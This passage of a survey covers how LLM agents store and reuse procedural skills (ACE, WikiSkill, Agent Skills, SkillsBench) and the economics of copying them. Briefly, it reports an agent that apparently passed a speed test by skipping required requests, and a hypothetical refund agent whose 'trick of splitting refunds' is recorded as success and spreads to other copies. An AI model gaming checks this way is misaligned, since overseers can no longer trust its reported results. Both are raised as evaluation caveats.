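Zhang and colleagues' system, ACE, keeps a list of separate entries called a playbook and uses the same language model in three roles. The generator attempts the task and points out which entries helped or misled it. The reflector works out what went right or wrong, using error messages, test results or the correct answer when available, and marks the entries as helpful, harmful or neutral. The curator compares these findings with the playbook and writes only what is missing. Ordinary code then adds the new entries, each with an identifier and counters for how often it has helped or harmed, and uses embeddings to find and merge near-duplicates.

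For the first-purchase task, ACE's curator might add the entry "The account page lists only recent orders. For the earliest one, open the full history and go to its last page." ReasoningBank instructs the model not to mention specific websites, whereas ACE instructs it to include details such as the exact format in which an app returns its data. Agent Workflow Memory would therefore save the route through the site, ReasoningBank a principle that applies to other sites, and ACE a fact about this one. If the layout changed and the ACE entry misled the agent, the reflector could mark that entry as harmful without changing the others.

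Adding entries one at a time accounted for much of ACE's advantage. The agent completed 76.2% of AppWorld's normal test tasks with this method, but 67.3% when the model rewrote the whole playbook at each update.

Zhang and colleagues also used the model DeepSeek-V3.1 to test how much ACE depends on correct answers. They ran the test on AppWorld and two financial benchmarks, FiNER and Formula. In FiNER the model labels items in company reports with one of 139 types, and in Formula it does financial calculations. The scores are percentages.

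| How ACE built the playbook | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| In advance, with correct answers | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| In advance, without correct answers | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| During the test, with correct answers | – | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| During the test, without correct answers | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

On AppWorld, the agent hardly needed the correct answers, because the reflector can learn from whether the agent's code runs or produces an error. (The score of 59.5 also benefited from a playbook built in advance; without it, the score was 56.1.) A wrong label in FiNER produces no error. Without correct answers, almost all of the gain on FiNER disappeared, and updating the playbook during the test made the model perform worse than it did with no playbook. The first-purchase task is more like FiNER, because the shop's website shows no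 error when the agent reports the wrong date.

In a separate test on FiNER, Zhang and colleagues told the reflector to produce harmful advice. Doing this once every five updates lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 76.1%, and doing it at every update lowered accuracy to 66.7%.

Building ACE's AppWorld playbook took about 2.6 hours and 357 attempts. GEPA, a method that improves an agent's instructions by generating and testing complete new versions, took 15 hours and 1,434 attempts and scored 46.4. Using the playbook increased the text the model had to read for each task from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000. It made the agent more successful but not much quicker, since the number of model calls fell by only 3%. Zhang and colleagues note that a provider can store the unchanging part of a prompt and charge less for it, which cut the bill for input by 83% in their test, although an agent without a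 playbook can use the same discount.

ACE builds its memory with a fixed three-role procedure chosen by its designers. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that also revises the procedure for building the memory. The system reached higher training accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many attempts.

### WikiSkill: keeping the evidence behind a skill

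*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) stores raw trajectories, interpretations of them and instructions (the skills) in separate places. No part of the system may edit the trajectories. The interpretations are kept in a wiki with pages on recurring failures and successful strategies. In each round, the agent attempts a set of training tasks. One model reads up to five failed and three successful attempts and updates the wiki. Another model reads the wiki, can also check the trajectories, and then proposes one new or revised skill.

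The harness tests the proposal on separate tasks with known answers and keeps it only if the score beats the best so far. Otherwise, it restores the old skills but does not roll back the wiki, and it adds the rejected text and its score to the wiki. The harness does not test wiki pages this way, and the system has no automatic way to remove them.

On ALFWorld, the model first proposed a general skill about acting towards the goal, which failed the test. With that failure on record, it next proposed a specific rule against putting an item back where it came from, because the agent had been stuck in loops, and this rule passed. When new kinds of loops appeared in later attempts, the model added a rule to perform each type of operation only once per item.

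WikiSkill raised the average score on five benchmarks from 49.5% to 68.1% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the best of three competing methods reached 56.1%. With Qwen-3.6-27B, a smaller open model, the average rose from 39.4% to 63.3%. When Tang and colleagues removed the wiki and ran Gemini on four of the benchmarks, the average fell from 63.7% to 48.7%. With no skills at all, it was 40.4%. Removing the wiki also removed the record of rejected proposals, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the pages from the benefit of knowing what had already failed.

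Each proposal requires a full run through the validation tasks, and on average the harness accepted only two or three out of eight. The validation sets were small. The web search set had ten tasks, so one lucky answer could get a skill accepted. Tang and colleagues repeated the whole process three times and averaged the results to reduce the effect of luck.

### What a lesson loses without its conditions

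A skill can pass a test without including the conditions under which it works. Qwen-3.5-4B, the smallest model that Tang and colleagues tested, wrote spreadsheet skills that recommended single-line Python commands, which helped it avoid errors. When they gave these skills to Gemini 3.5 Flash, its score on spreadsheet tasks dropped from 50.5% to 18.1%. The advice kept Gemini from writing the longer scripts it could handle, and extra diagnostic steps used up its limited number of actions. The skills omitted the fact that the advice was for a model that struggles with long scripts. Each WikiSkill skill comes with a file that links it to the wiki pages behind it, so a person could trace the reason for the advice, but the agent receives only the skill.

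A lesson can also turn the details of one task into a general rule. Zhang and colleagues print the instructions that GEPA produced for AppWorld. The instructions on file organisation tell the agent to move files from March to a folder called Rome, files from April to Santorini and all others to Berlin. Those on splitting bills tell it to describe every payment request as being for cable. These details presumably came from particular training tasks, but the instructions don't limit them to those tasks.

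Part of a rule can be lost even between two lines of the same analysis. In an example from ACE's reflector prompt, an agent fetched a fixed number of pages from a music app and found only 10 of 23 playlists. The recommended correction is to keep requesting pages until one comes back empty. The "key insight" below it is to always use an endless loop for pages of results, with no mention of when to stop.

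The entry for the first-purchase task also leaves out a condition, since going to the last page of the order history works only if the shop lists the newest orders first. On a site that lists the oldest first, an agent following the advice would again report the latest purchase. If the entry read "This shop lists the newest orders first, so the earliest is on the last page", the agent could check the order of the dates before following the advice.

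## Skill folders that any agent can load, and what SkillsBench measured

Each system described so far stores its lessons or programs in a format of its own. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced a common format, Agent Skills, in which a skill is a folder of ordinary files that a person or a model can write. The folder must contain a file named SKILL.md. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, this file starts with a few labelled fields and continues with instructions in plain formatted text. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and other resources such as templates. For the refund procedure from earlier, the file might look like this:

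```
---
name: file-refund
description: File a refund in the shop's accounting system. Use when
  a customer asks for money back on an existing order.
---
1. Find the order and check the refund amount.
2. Look up the approval limit in references/refund-policy.md.
   Above the limit, get an approval code from a manager.
3. Run scripts/check_form.py on the form, then submit it.
4. Stop when the system returns a confirmation number. After two
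   rejections, pass the request to a person.
```

The format's website, Agent Skills, divides loading into discovery, activation and execution. When the agent starts, the harness gives the model only the name and description of each installed skill. If a customer then asks for a refund and the model judges this skill relevant, it reads the rest of SKILL.md. It opens the policy file only when it reaches step 2, and in step 3 it can run the script without reading its code. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a PDF skill that keeps its instructions for filling in forms in a separate file, which an agent need not read for other PDF tasks.

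Staged loading saves a lot of context. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) reports that public skills have a median length of about 1,800 tokens. Loading 50 skills that long would take 90,000 tokens, whereas 50 descriptions of 100 tokens each would take 5,000. But until the model opens the file, it has only the skill's name and description. If the description above were "Helps with accounting", a model dealing with an unhappy customer might never open the file, and the correct instructions inside would have no effect. Anthropic therefore advises skill authors to pay special attention to these two fields.

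Anthropic first supported the format in its own products, including the coding agent Claude Code, and published it as an open standard on 18 December 2025. The developer Willison (2025) noted that the standard's website already listed OpenCode, Cursor, Amp, Letta, goose, GitHub and VS Code, and that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had joined them by 20 December. By November 2026 every major agent harness came with skills, according to *SkillBuffBench* (2026). Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in public collections, and most of those they could inspect contained only a SKILL.md file. Because anyone can publish a malicious skill, Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources.

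### How SkillsBench tests a skill

SkillsBench measures how much a skill helps by giving an agent the same task with and without it. Li and colleagues received 400 proposed tasks from 142 contributors and kept 87, in eight domains. One task is to identify flood risks from river records, and another is to build pivot tables in a spreadsheet. They estimate that a human specialist would need one to four hours for 53 of the tasks and longer for another 28. Each attempt runs in a fresh container, an isolated computing environment that holds the task's data. A test script, rather than a language model, then checks the output, and the attempt passes only if every check succeeds.

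With no skills, the agent receives only the task instruction. With curated skills, which human experts wrote or selected, the agent's container also has a folder of skills, but the instruction doesn't mention them. With self-generated skills, a model writes the folder before the attempt. Reviewers rejected curated skills that contained expected outputs, task-specific file names or commands copied from the solution, so that the skills wouldn't give away the answers.

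The benchmark's results have changed between versions.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks evaluated | 84 in 11 domains | 87 in 8 domains |
| Combinations of model and harness | 7 | 18 |
| Effect of curated skills | +16.2 points | +16.6 points |
| Effect of self-generated skills | −1.3 points | −8.1, −11.3 and −11.5 points |

Some later papers give the effect of self-generated skills as 0.0 points, but the February version gives −1.3 and describes it as "negligible or negative". The June version has no overall average, because Li and colleagues ran a new procedure on only three of the 18 combinations. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because the tasks have changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the current 87 tasks with an earlier set of 86 and found only 79 in both, some with altered instructions or skills.

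The gain from curated skills is also larger than a user should expect from installing a skill at random. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by quality. On their 12-point scale, the benchmark's skills average 10.1 and public skills 6.2. Each task also came with its own skills, so the agents did not have to search a large library. *SkillBuffBench* is designed to compare curated skills with automatic selection from an installed library, for agents with and without memory, but its first version describes only the design and the tasks.

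### Where curated skills helped and where they hurt

In the June version, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 25.7 points for GLM 5.1. A weaker agent has more failures to correct, so Li and colleagues also calculate the gain as a share of what the agent failed without skills:

g = (p_skills − p_none) / (1 − p_none)

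With skills, GPT-5.5 rose from 51.5% to 67.3% in the OpenHands harness, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 26.9% to 50.1%. DeepSeek gained more points, but skills removed about a third of each model's failures (g is about 0.33 for GPT-5.5 and 0.32 for DeepSeek).

The effect also depended on the subject of the task:

| Domain | Gain (points) | Curated skills | No skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
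| Media and content production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

In the February version, the gains varied more, from 51.9 points in healthcare to 4.5 in software engineering. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where the training data contains few examples of the procedure. The flood task fits this explanation. Without skills, agents improvised with simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of attempts passed. The skill named the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and gave the function calls for fitting it, which raised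 the pass rate to 68.5%.

In the February version, 16 of the 84 tasks had lower pass rates with skills, and one on merging taxonomies fell by 39.3 points. For the June version, Li and colleagues read attempts at tasks with negative effects. On a cruise-control task, the skill led agents to a heavy optimisation method when a simpler one would have worked. On an exam-scheduling task, a generic recipe replaced a better approach that the models would have taken without it. Other skills prescribed a tool that the agents couldn't debug. These explanations are plausible, but chance could easily produce declines this small. Each task had 54 attempts per condition, so the 7.4-point drop in exam scheduling amounts to four fewer passes, and the 5.6-point drop in cruise control to three.

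Long skills helped less than short ones. Li and colleagues sorted the tasks by the total length of their SKILL.md files. The gain was 19.0 points for the shortest quarter, 21.5 for the next quarter, 14.5 for most of the longer half, and 0.7 for the longest 5%. Tasks with up to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, compared with 10.1 for tasks with four or more. But the longest group contains just five tasks, and these comparisons are between different tasks. Tasks that need long documents may be harder to help with for other reasons. Testing whether length itself reduces the gain would require shortening the skills for a task and running that task again.

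### Why an agent can fail with a skill available

Pass rates don't show whether a failed attempt had a bad skill, the wrong skill, or a good skill that the agent misused. *Demystifying Agent Skills*, in which Jiang and colleagues wrote skills from mixtures of successful and failed attempts, examines these possibilities separately. They assembled 528 sets of three attempts at the same task. In each set, one agent had no memory, one had cleaned records of earlier attempts, and one had a skill written from those records. A language model then classified how each attempt succeeded or failed.

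Agents with skills succeeded in 61.9% of attempts, compared with 55.9% for agents with records. One task was to get a web shop's checkout under 800 milliseconds. The checkout has to fetch the user, the shop's settings and the user's profile, and it can't request the profile until it has the user. The agent without memory produced a checkout that took 7 milliseconds, apparently because it skipped the requests. The agent with records fetched the user and the settings together but waited for both before requesting the profile, and its checkout took 915 milliseconds. The skill included a rule to start each request as soon as its inputs are ready. The agent that followed this rule got the checkout down to about 711 milliseconds and passed.

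However, with Gemini on Terminal-Bench Pro, another set of command-line tasks, records did better than skills in five of the six mixtures of successes and failures. Across the 528 sets, agents without any memory succeeded 59.1% of the time. Agents with skills did 2.8 points better, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The average for skills includes those written entirely from failures, which usually did harm.

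The classification shows which failures skills prevented and which they introduced:

| Main failure, as a share of all attempts | No memory | Records | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the software environment | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Wrong output format | 7.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Wrong algorithm or logic | 8.3% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Inspecting the work without running it | 12.5% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
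| Running out of time | 1.7% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Misapplying or ignoring a skill | 0.8% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Skills nearly eliminated set-up failures, because a set-up sequence that worked once will usually work again. They hardly reduced logic errors, which require rethinking the problem. In one attempt in ten, the agent had a skill but ignored it, followed it mechanically or missed one of its conditions. These labels are approximate. The model marked 10.4% of the attempts without memory as successes guided by a skill, although Jiang and colleagues had given those agents no skills.

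By the same classification, 65.7% of skills worked by giving the agent a reliable order of steps and checks, and only 4.5% by supplying knowledge it lacked. This seems to conflict with the flood task, where the skill helped mainly by naming a statistical distribution. The difference is probably due to who wrote the skills. Jiang and colleagues had a model write theirs from an agent's own attempts, so they could contain little that the agent had not already found, whereas a human expert can add something the agent would never have tried.

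Choosing a skill becomes harder when the alternatives are similar. Jiang and colleagues placed the right skills for each SkillsBench task in pools of 5 to 100 skills. When they ranked five skills by embedding similarity, the top match was right 97.7% of the time if the others were random, but 70.5% if the others were similar. With 100 similar skills, it was right 53.4% of the time. When agents attempted the tasks with the whole pool installed, the share of opened skills that belonged to the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3% as the pool grew from 5 to 100. The agents still opened more than half of the right skills. Gemini's share fell to 0.7%, about what an agent would get by opening every folder, which staged loading is meant to avoid.

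The pass rate stayed almost level, at 36.4% with 5 skills and 39.3% with 100. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that opening exactly the right skill is neither necessary nor sufficient. But they didn't test the agent without skills, so they can't rule out that the skills helped little at any pool size. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed between 36% and 39% of attempts with these pools. Li and colleagues used the same model and harness on a slightly different set of tasks, and measured 36.0% without skills and 60.8% with only each task's own skills.

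Any agent can load a skill folder, but the folder doesn't help every agent equally. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed about the same share of tasks in Claude Code (43.0%) as in OpenHands (42.1%). With the same curated skills, it passed 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to how each harness presents skills and runs the agent. In the February version, they saw agents in some harnesses acknowledge a skill but not use it.

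### Skills that a model writes for itself

The self-generated condition in the June version uses two sessions. In the first, an agent receives the task and Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing skills. The agent is told to inspect the environment only as far as necessary and not to solve the task. In the second session, a fresh agent attempts the task with only the new skills installed. The agent that writes the skills therefore has no completed attempt to learn from and never sees a test result.

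Li and colleagues examined individual attempts to find out why this lowered the pass rate. Of twelve attempts with Codex and Gemini CLI, ten never opened or mentioned the generated skills. On one Claude Code task, the writing used up the attempt. The first agent had even produced a correct file, but saved it in a temporary folder because it was not supposed to solve the task. On another task, the generated skill stated as a "critical gotcha" that a 3D scan was measured in millimetres. The solving agents ran its script without question and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill for that task warns against this very assumption. (Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well.)

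Unread skills can explain the lack of a gain but not a loss of 11 points, because an agent that never opens a skill should do about as well as an agent without one. Codex and Gemini CLI also wrote their skills in advance, so the writing can't have taken time from the attempts. The loss must come from the skills that agents did use or from some other difference between the runs. Li and colleagues picked the twelve attempts from tasks with extreme gaps, so unread skills may be less common in other attempts.

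The test fairly measures skills that a model writes before trying a task, but most of the systems in the previous section write their lessons afterwards. Anthropic likewise recommends working through a task with Claude and then asking it to record what succeeded and what went wrong. Jiang and colleagues followed this order in experiments that included SkillsBench tasks. With skills written from five successful attempts, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 50.8% to 72.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 47.6% to 74.3%. These gains are as large as those from curated skills in the main test.

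Some of these gains depended on feedback. In one comparison on Terminal-Bench 2, Jiang and colleagues gave the skill writer three successful and two failed attempts. Gemini passed 74.6% of trials when the writer was told which attempts had succeeded, 40.0% when it wasn't, and 50.0% without any skill. A writer that isn't told may present a failed approach as the method to follow.

This second test is too generous in another way, because the agents practised on the same tasks they were later tested on. The writer's prompt forbade task-specific paths and data, but a skill can still carry over the approach that solved that task. The best result for self-generated skills in SkillsBench had this problem too. For a task about fixing a web page's shifting layout, the generated skill listed the components at fault and every element the test would check.

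A fairer test would let an agent practise on some tasks, with feedback, and then give it new tasks of the same kind. The ACE experiments on AppWorld did roughly this with a playbook built in advance. The SkillLearnBench benchmark could support such a test for skill folders. *Evolve Where It Matters* describes it as grouping real-world tasks into families with several instances each.

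## What copying and recombining procedures is worth

A skill takes effort to write and check but almost none to copy. In that respect it is a kind of capital, like a machine that a firm buys once and uses for years. Unlike a machine, a skill file doesn't wear out with use, and a thousand agents can load it at once. A skill does lose value when its circumstances change, for example when the shop raises its approval limit, so its owner still has to maintain it.

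### When a skill pays for itself

Let c be the cost of making and checking a skill, and s the amount it saves each time an agent uses it correctly. Every use also costs r, for finding the skill and reading it. With probability p the use goes wrong, because the skill contains a mistake or doesn't fit the task, and the damage is then L. On average, one use is worth

v = (1 − p)s − pL − r

If v is positive, the skill has paid for itself after c / v uses. Otherwise it never does.

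In an invented example, the refund skill costs $40 to make and check, saves $0.50 per correct use, costs $0.05 to retrieve, and does $2 of damage when it goes wrong. If 5% of uses go wrong, the average gain per use is 0.95 × $0.50 − 0.05 × $2 − $0.05 = $0.325, and the skill recovers the $40 after 124 uses. The last two columns of the table show the total gain or loss after subtracting the $40.

| Chance of a wrong use (p) | Net value per use | Uses needed to pay | One agent, 10 uses | 1,000 agents, 10 uses each |
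|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $0.325 | 124 | −$36.75 | +$3,210 |
| 0.10 | $0.20 | 200 | −$38.00 | +$1,960 |
| 0.18 | $0 | never | −$40.00 | −$40 |
| 0.20 | −$0.05 | never | −$40.50 | −$540 |

A skill isn't worth making for one agent that needs it only ten times, but it is well worth making if a thousand such agents can copy it and its error rate, p, is low. The break-even error rate is (s − r) / (s + L), which is 0.18 here. At p = 0.20, each use loses five cents, so copying the skill to more agents increases the total loss.

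Lowering p by one percentage point is worth 2.5 cents per use, or 25 cents over ten uses and $250 over ten thousand. The owner of a widely shared skill should therefore spend much more on checking it than the owner of a private one. If re-checking the skill costs $13 a month, agents have to use it 40 times a month at p = 0.05 to cover that upkeep.

Experiments seldom report these quantities in money. For instance, SkillsBench's average gain of 16.6 points from curated skills is worth much more where failures are expensive than where the agent can simply try again. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the resources an agent uses into the tokens it generates, its tool calls, its use of memory and its retries. In these terms, s is what a skill saves on tokens, tool calls and retries, and r is what using memory adds. The two can nearly cancel out, as they did for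 ReasoningBank, which saved steps but no tokens. Recurring tasks, like those in the Continual-ARC test, are the natural place to measure s.

How many tokens retrieval uses depends heavily on what the system stores. In a comparison by Mi and colleagues, ExpeL added about 5,200 tokens to the prompt at every step. Their own system, Skill-Pro, added 273 tokens and retrieved a skill at 59% of steps. Its whole pool of skills took up 816 tokens, while ExpeL's store held 294,000.

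They also tested the effect of checking new skills, using an agent that played Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden code. The agent scored 0.606 on average with the full system, 0.453 when every newly written skill entered the pool unchecked, and 0.482 with only the initial skills and no revisions. Unchecked learning therefore did slightly worse than no learning, but scores varied widely between episodes, so the exact differences are uncertain.

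Their check is cheap because it reuses old trajectories. For each past action, it computes the ratio

ρ = (probability of the action with the new skill) / (probability of the action with the old skill)

A candidate skill scores well if it makes the agent more likely to take actions that led to better-than-average results and less likely to take the others. The formula limits the credit for large changes. The best candidate enters the pool only if its score is above zero, and about 40% of candidates fail this check. The check requires no new episodes, but it can evaluate a skill only on actions the agent has already tried.

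### What a copy is worth to another agent

The calculation for a thousand agents assumed that the skill works equally well for all of them. Tang and colleagues tested this assumption by giving the skills that one model had developed with WikiSkill to other models. These are their scores on spreadsheet tasks, in per cent:

| Model using the skills | No skills | Skills from Qwen-3.5-4B | Skills from Qwen-3.6-27B | Skills from Gemini 3.5 Flash |
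|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6 | 21.1 | 33.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3 | 25.0 | 50.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3 | 37.1 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.5 | 18.1 | 63.4 | 76.6 |

Skills from the two stronger models helped every model that received them. Qwen-3.5-9B did better with the 27B model's skills than with its own, reaching 33.6%. Qwen-3.5-4B's skills, which included advice to write single-line commands, had no effect on the 27B model and harmed Gemma and Gemini. On questions about long documents, however, the 4B model's skills lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% and raised the 27B model's from 42.1% to 52.9%. The 4B model had found a useful search procedure but couldn't reliably carry it out.

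Other experiments mostly found gains, though of very different sizes. In *EvoMoSkill* (2026), all 18 transfers among three models beat working without skills, by 2.85 to 50 points, but a library trained for the model that used it was always better than a borrowed one. This differs from the WikiSkill results, perhaps because weaker models in WikiSkill had to write their own skills, so skills from a better author helped them. In *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), GPT-4o produced a library that six models then used unchanged. With it, Qwen3.5-9B completed 98.5% of household tasks in ALFWorld, slightly more than GPT-4o's 96.3%. The number of turns fell in every test, by 7.7% to 68.2%.

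A model's score without skills poorly predicts how much it will gain from them. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), two models scored 72.4 and 73.5 on their own, but the same memory package added 15.6 points to the first and 4.8 to the second. On a set of customer-service tasks for a shop, the smallest model gained 13.4 points, while three larger ones showed no measurable gain. *EpiCon* (2026) reports that a shared bank of experience added an average of 3.2 points when a different model used it and 4.2 when a different harness did.

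Procedures also pick up details specific to the job they come from. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, built a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks across six professional roles. They refined one version of a PDF-handling skill on project managers' tasks and another on data scientists' tasks. Each version raised scores in its own role, by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists. Swapping the versions lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers extract text from a PDF to summarise it for executives, while data scientists extract it to feed into an analysis, so advice that suits one purpose hinders the other.

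A skill can also fit its training tasks without generalizing. In the same study, a system called EvoSkill improved skills using a narrow range of experience, and it gained 14.9 points on the training tasks but lost 2.7 on held-out ones. For this reason, the review *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between repeating the same episode, solving a new variant, and applying a procedure to a different kind of task. An agent may succeed at a repeated episode just by copying an old answer. The review also cites evidence that raw trajectories can harm later performance where abstract lessons don't, mostly on tasks the agent couldn't already solve.

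General advice about how to work transfers best across kinds of task. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) separates stored skills into rules for controlling the whole task, rules of thumb for particular situations, instructions for tools, and scripts. The general control rules were useful across the widest range of benchmarks, while the tool instructions and scripts needed a closer match to the task. An owner can use this distinction when sharing a skill. For the refund skill, "look up the approval limit first" could go to every shop, while the $100 limit stays in one shop's own files. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes a memory system of this kind, in which users share general guidance but keep personal constraints in their own memories.

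### Combining old procedures into new ones

A library's owner can also combine skills. In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) builds a theory of economic growth on combinations of existing ideas. He compares invention to an agricultural research station crossing existing plants to breed better ones. Each success becomes material for further crosses. After someone invents the light bulb, for example, people can combine it with other things to make a desk lamp or a headlight.

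The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through the arithmetic of such models. A set of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, they add 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, and the 6,076 new pairs add about 61 more ideas. Growth looks modest for several rounds and then explodes, with 153 million untested pairs in the sixth round.

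Someone has to test the combinations, though. If each test costs $1 million, all of US GDP in 2020 would have paid for 21 million tests. Weitzman emphasises that once people can think of more combinations than they can afford to test, growth depends on how many they can afford to test.

The same limit applies to a skill library. Suppose it holds 100 skills and testing a pair costs $40, as much as making and checking the invented refund skill. Testing all 4,950 pairs would cost $198,000. If 1% of the pairs were useful, each useful one would cost about $4,000 to find. At a gain of $0.325 per use, agents would have to use it more than 12,000 times to recover that cost. If inexpensive screening could raise the share of useful pairs among those tested to 20%, the testing cost per useful pair would fall to $200, and agents would need 616 uses to break even.

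Starting and stopping conditions can provide part of that first look. The refund skill ends when a confirmation number arrives, so a skill that emails the customer that number can follow it, but there is no reason to run a password reset next. A language model can also propose only the combinations that seem sensible. But a pair that looks compatible may still fail in use, and the chance of failure grows with each skill added to a chain. If ten skills each work 95% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works only about 60% of the time.

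The same essay describes a later model by the economist Charles Jones, in which combinations vary in quality instead of being either useful or useless. If their quality follows a bell curve centred on zero, the first improvement takes about two tries. Once the best result is five standard deviations above the centre, the next improvement takes more than three million. The rapid growth in the number of possible combinations can make up for this, but only if inventors can sort through them without spending any time or resources. Other economists doubt that even a very capable AI could keep sorting through them, since 266 ideas already have about as many possible combinations as the observable universe has atoms.

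Agents have done little of this combining so far, as the low reuse of programs in the ARC-AGI-3 study and the rerun of Voyager showed. Writing skills from pooled experience has worked better. Belikova and colleagues found that skills built from several models' trajectories reached 73.1% accuracy across models, while those built from one model's trajectories reached between 36.0% and 59.4%. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents did better as the pool of memories grew and covered more kinds of task. Some transferred memories still did harm, for instance when an agent copied a procedure where it didn't fit or relied on a check that proved nothing.

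### Patel's argument about copied workers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the economics of copying to whole companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines a future in which AI can do almost any job a person can. Today a firm has to find and train each skilled engineer separately. In that future, a firm could train an AI engineer once and spread the cost over thousands of copies, so it could afford to give them much deeper expertise. It could also copy a whole team whose members work well together.

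Merging what the copies learn might matter even more. Each copy would gain experience with its own customers and projects, and a central model would absorb all of it and pass it on. Patel draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that societies innovate faster when ideas spread easily through a large population. A firm with millions of AI workers would have such a population, and ideas would spread through it with almost no difficulty. The firm could also start a hundred others with the same workers, knowledge and habits, which a successful company can't do today, and the best versions would spread.

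In the break-even calculation, copying makes the number of uses so large that c hardly matters. The result then depends on v, the value of each use, and all the objections are about v.

Local knowledge makes a copy less useful outside the place where it learned. The PDF skill helped in one role and hurt in another, even though both roles were in departments of the same imagined technology company. Patel's proposal partly addresses this, because the central model would receive every department's experience and could send out specialised copies. The results with pooled trajectories support his proposal, so merging experience from many places looks more valuable than copying one very good worker everywhere.

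Differences between models wouldn't affect exact copies, but they would matter once the firm replaced its models or, as Patel expects, made smaller copies for particular jobs. Procedures may keep most of their value when a model is replaced. *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gained between 10.7 and 32.8 points on five kinds of reasoning task by using procedures learned with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Moving procedures to smaller copies is riskier, because in WikiSkill some experience lost its value when moved between large and small models, in either direction.

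The most serious objection is that improvements are hard to verify. A million workers would suggest more improvements than anyone could test, so the firm would run into Weitzman's limit. It would also need a reliable way to tell improvements from mistakes. If one copy of the refund agent learned the trick of splitting refunds, the accounting system would record successes, and merging would pass the trick on to all the other copies. Patel accepts part of this objection in his essay, writing that planning inside a firm needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide slowly, and that a very large firm risks losing touch with the market. He puts the chance that the whole picture is roughly right at 25%.

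This evidence comes from stored text and programs, whereas Patel is discussing copies of whole trained models, including judgment that nobody has written down. Copying a model's weights would preserve more than a skill file does, but it would preserve mistakes just as accurately, and they would be harder to find.

### How the first choice can last

Copying can also keep an inferior procedure in use. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied why this happens with technologies. His *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may choose either side of the road. As more drivers pick one side, the others have more reason to pick it too. Eventually everyone drives on the same side, and chance events early on may have decided which one.

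In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), each technology improves as more people adopt it. In one version of the model, everyone receives these payoffs:

| Previous adoptions of the technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person chooses A, because it gives 10 and B gives 4. That makes A slightly better for the second person, who also chooses it. The same thing happens with each person after that, so nobody ever tries B. After 90 adoptions the next person gets 19 from A, but would have got 31 from B if everyone before had chosen it. Each choice was sensible when it was made, but the group still ended up worse off, which economists call lock-in.

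The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Puffert's *Path Dependence* summarises Paul David's 1985 argument. Typing schools first taught eight-finger touch-typing on QWERTY machines. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. David identified three conditions for such a process: the parts of a system have to fit together, a method becomes more valuable as more people use it, and investments are hard to reverse.

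Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can see a bad outcome coming and act to prevent it. The owner of technology B could sell it below cost at first and make a profit later. If nobody does this, switching may cost more than it would gain, in which case staying with A is efficient. They also showed that the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Puffert replies that in the cases that interest David and Arthur, people could not foresee the payoffs, and a method can become standard before anyone knows which is better. Liebowitz and Margolis also never addressed the role of typing schools.

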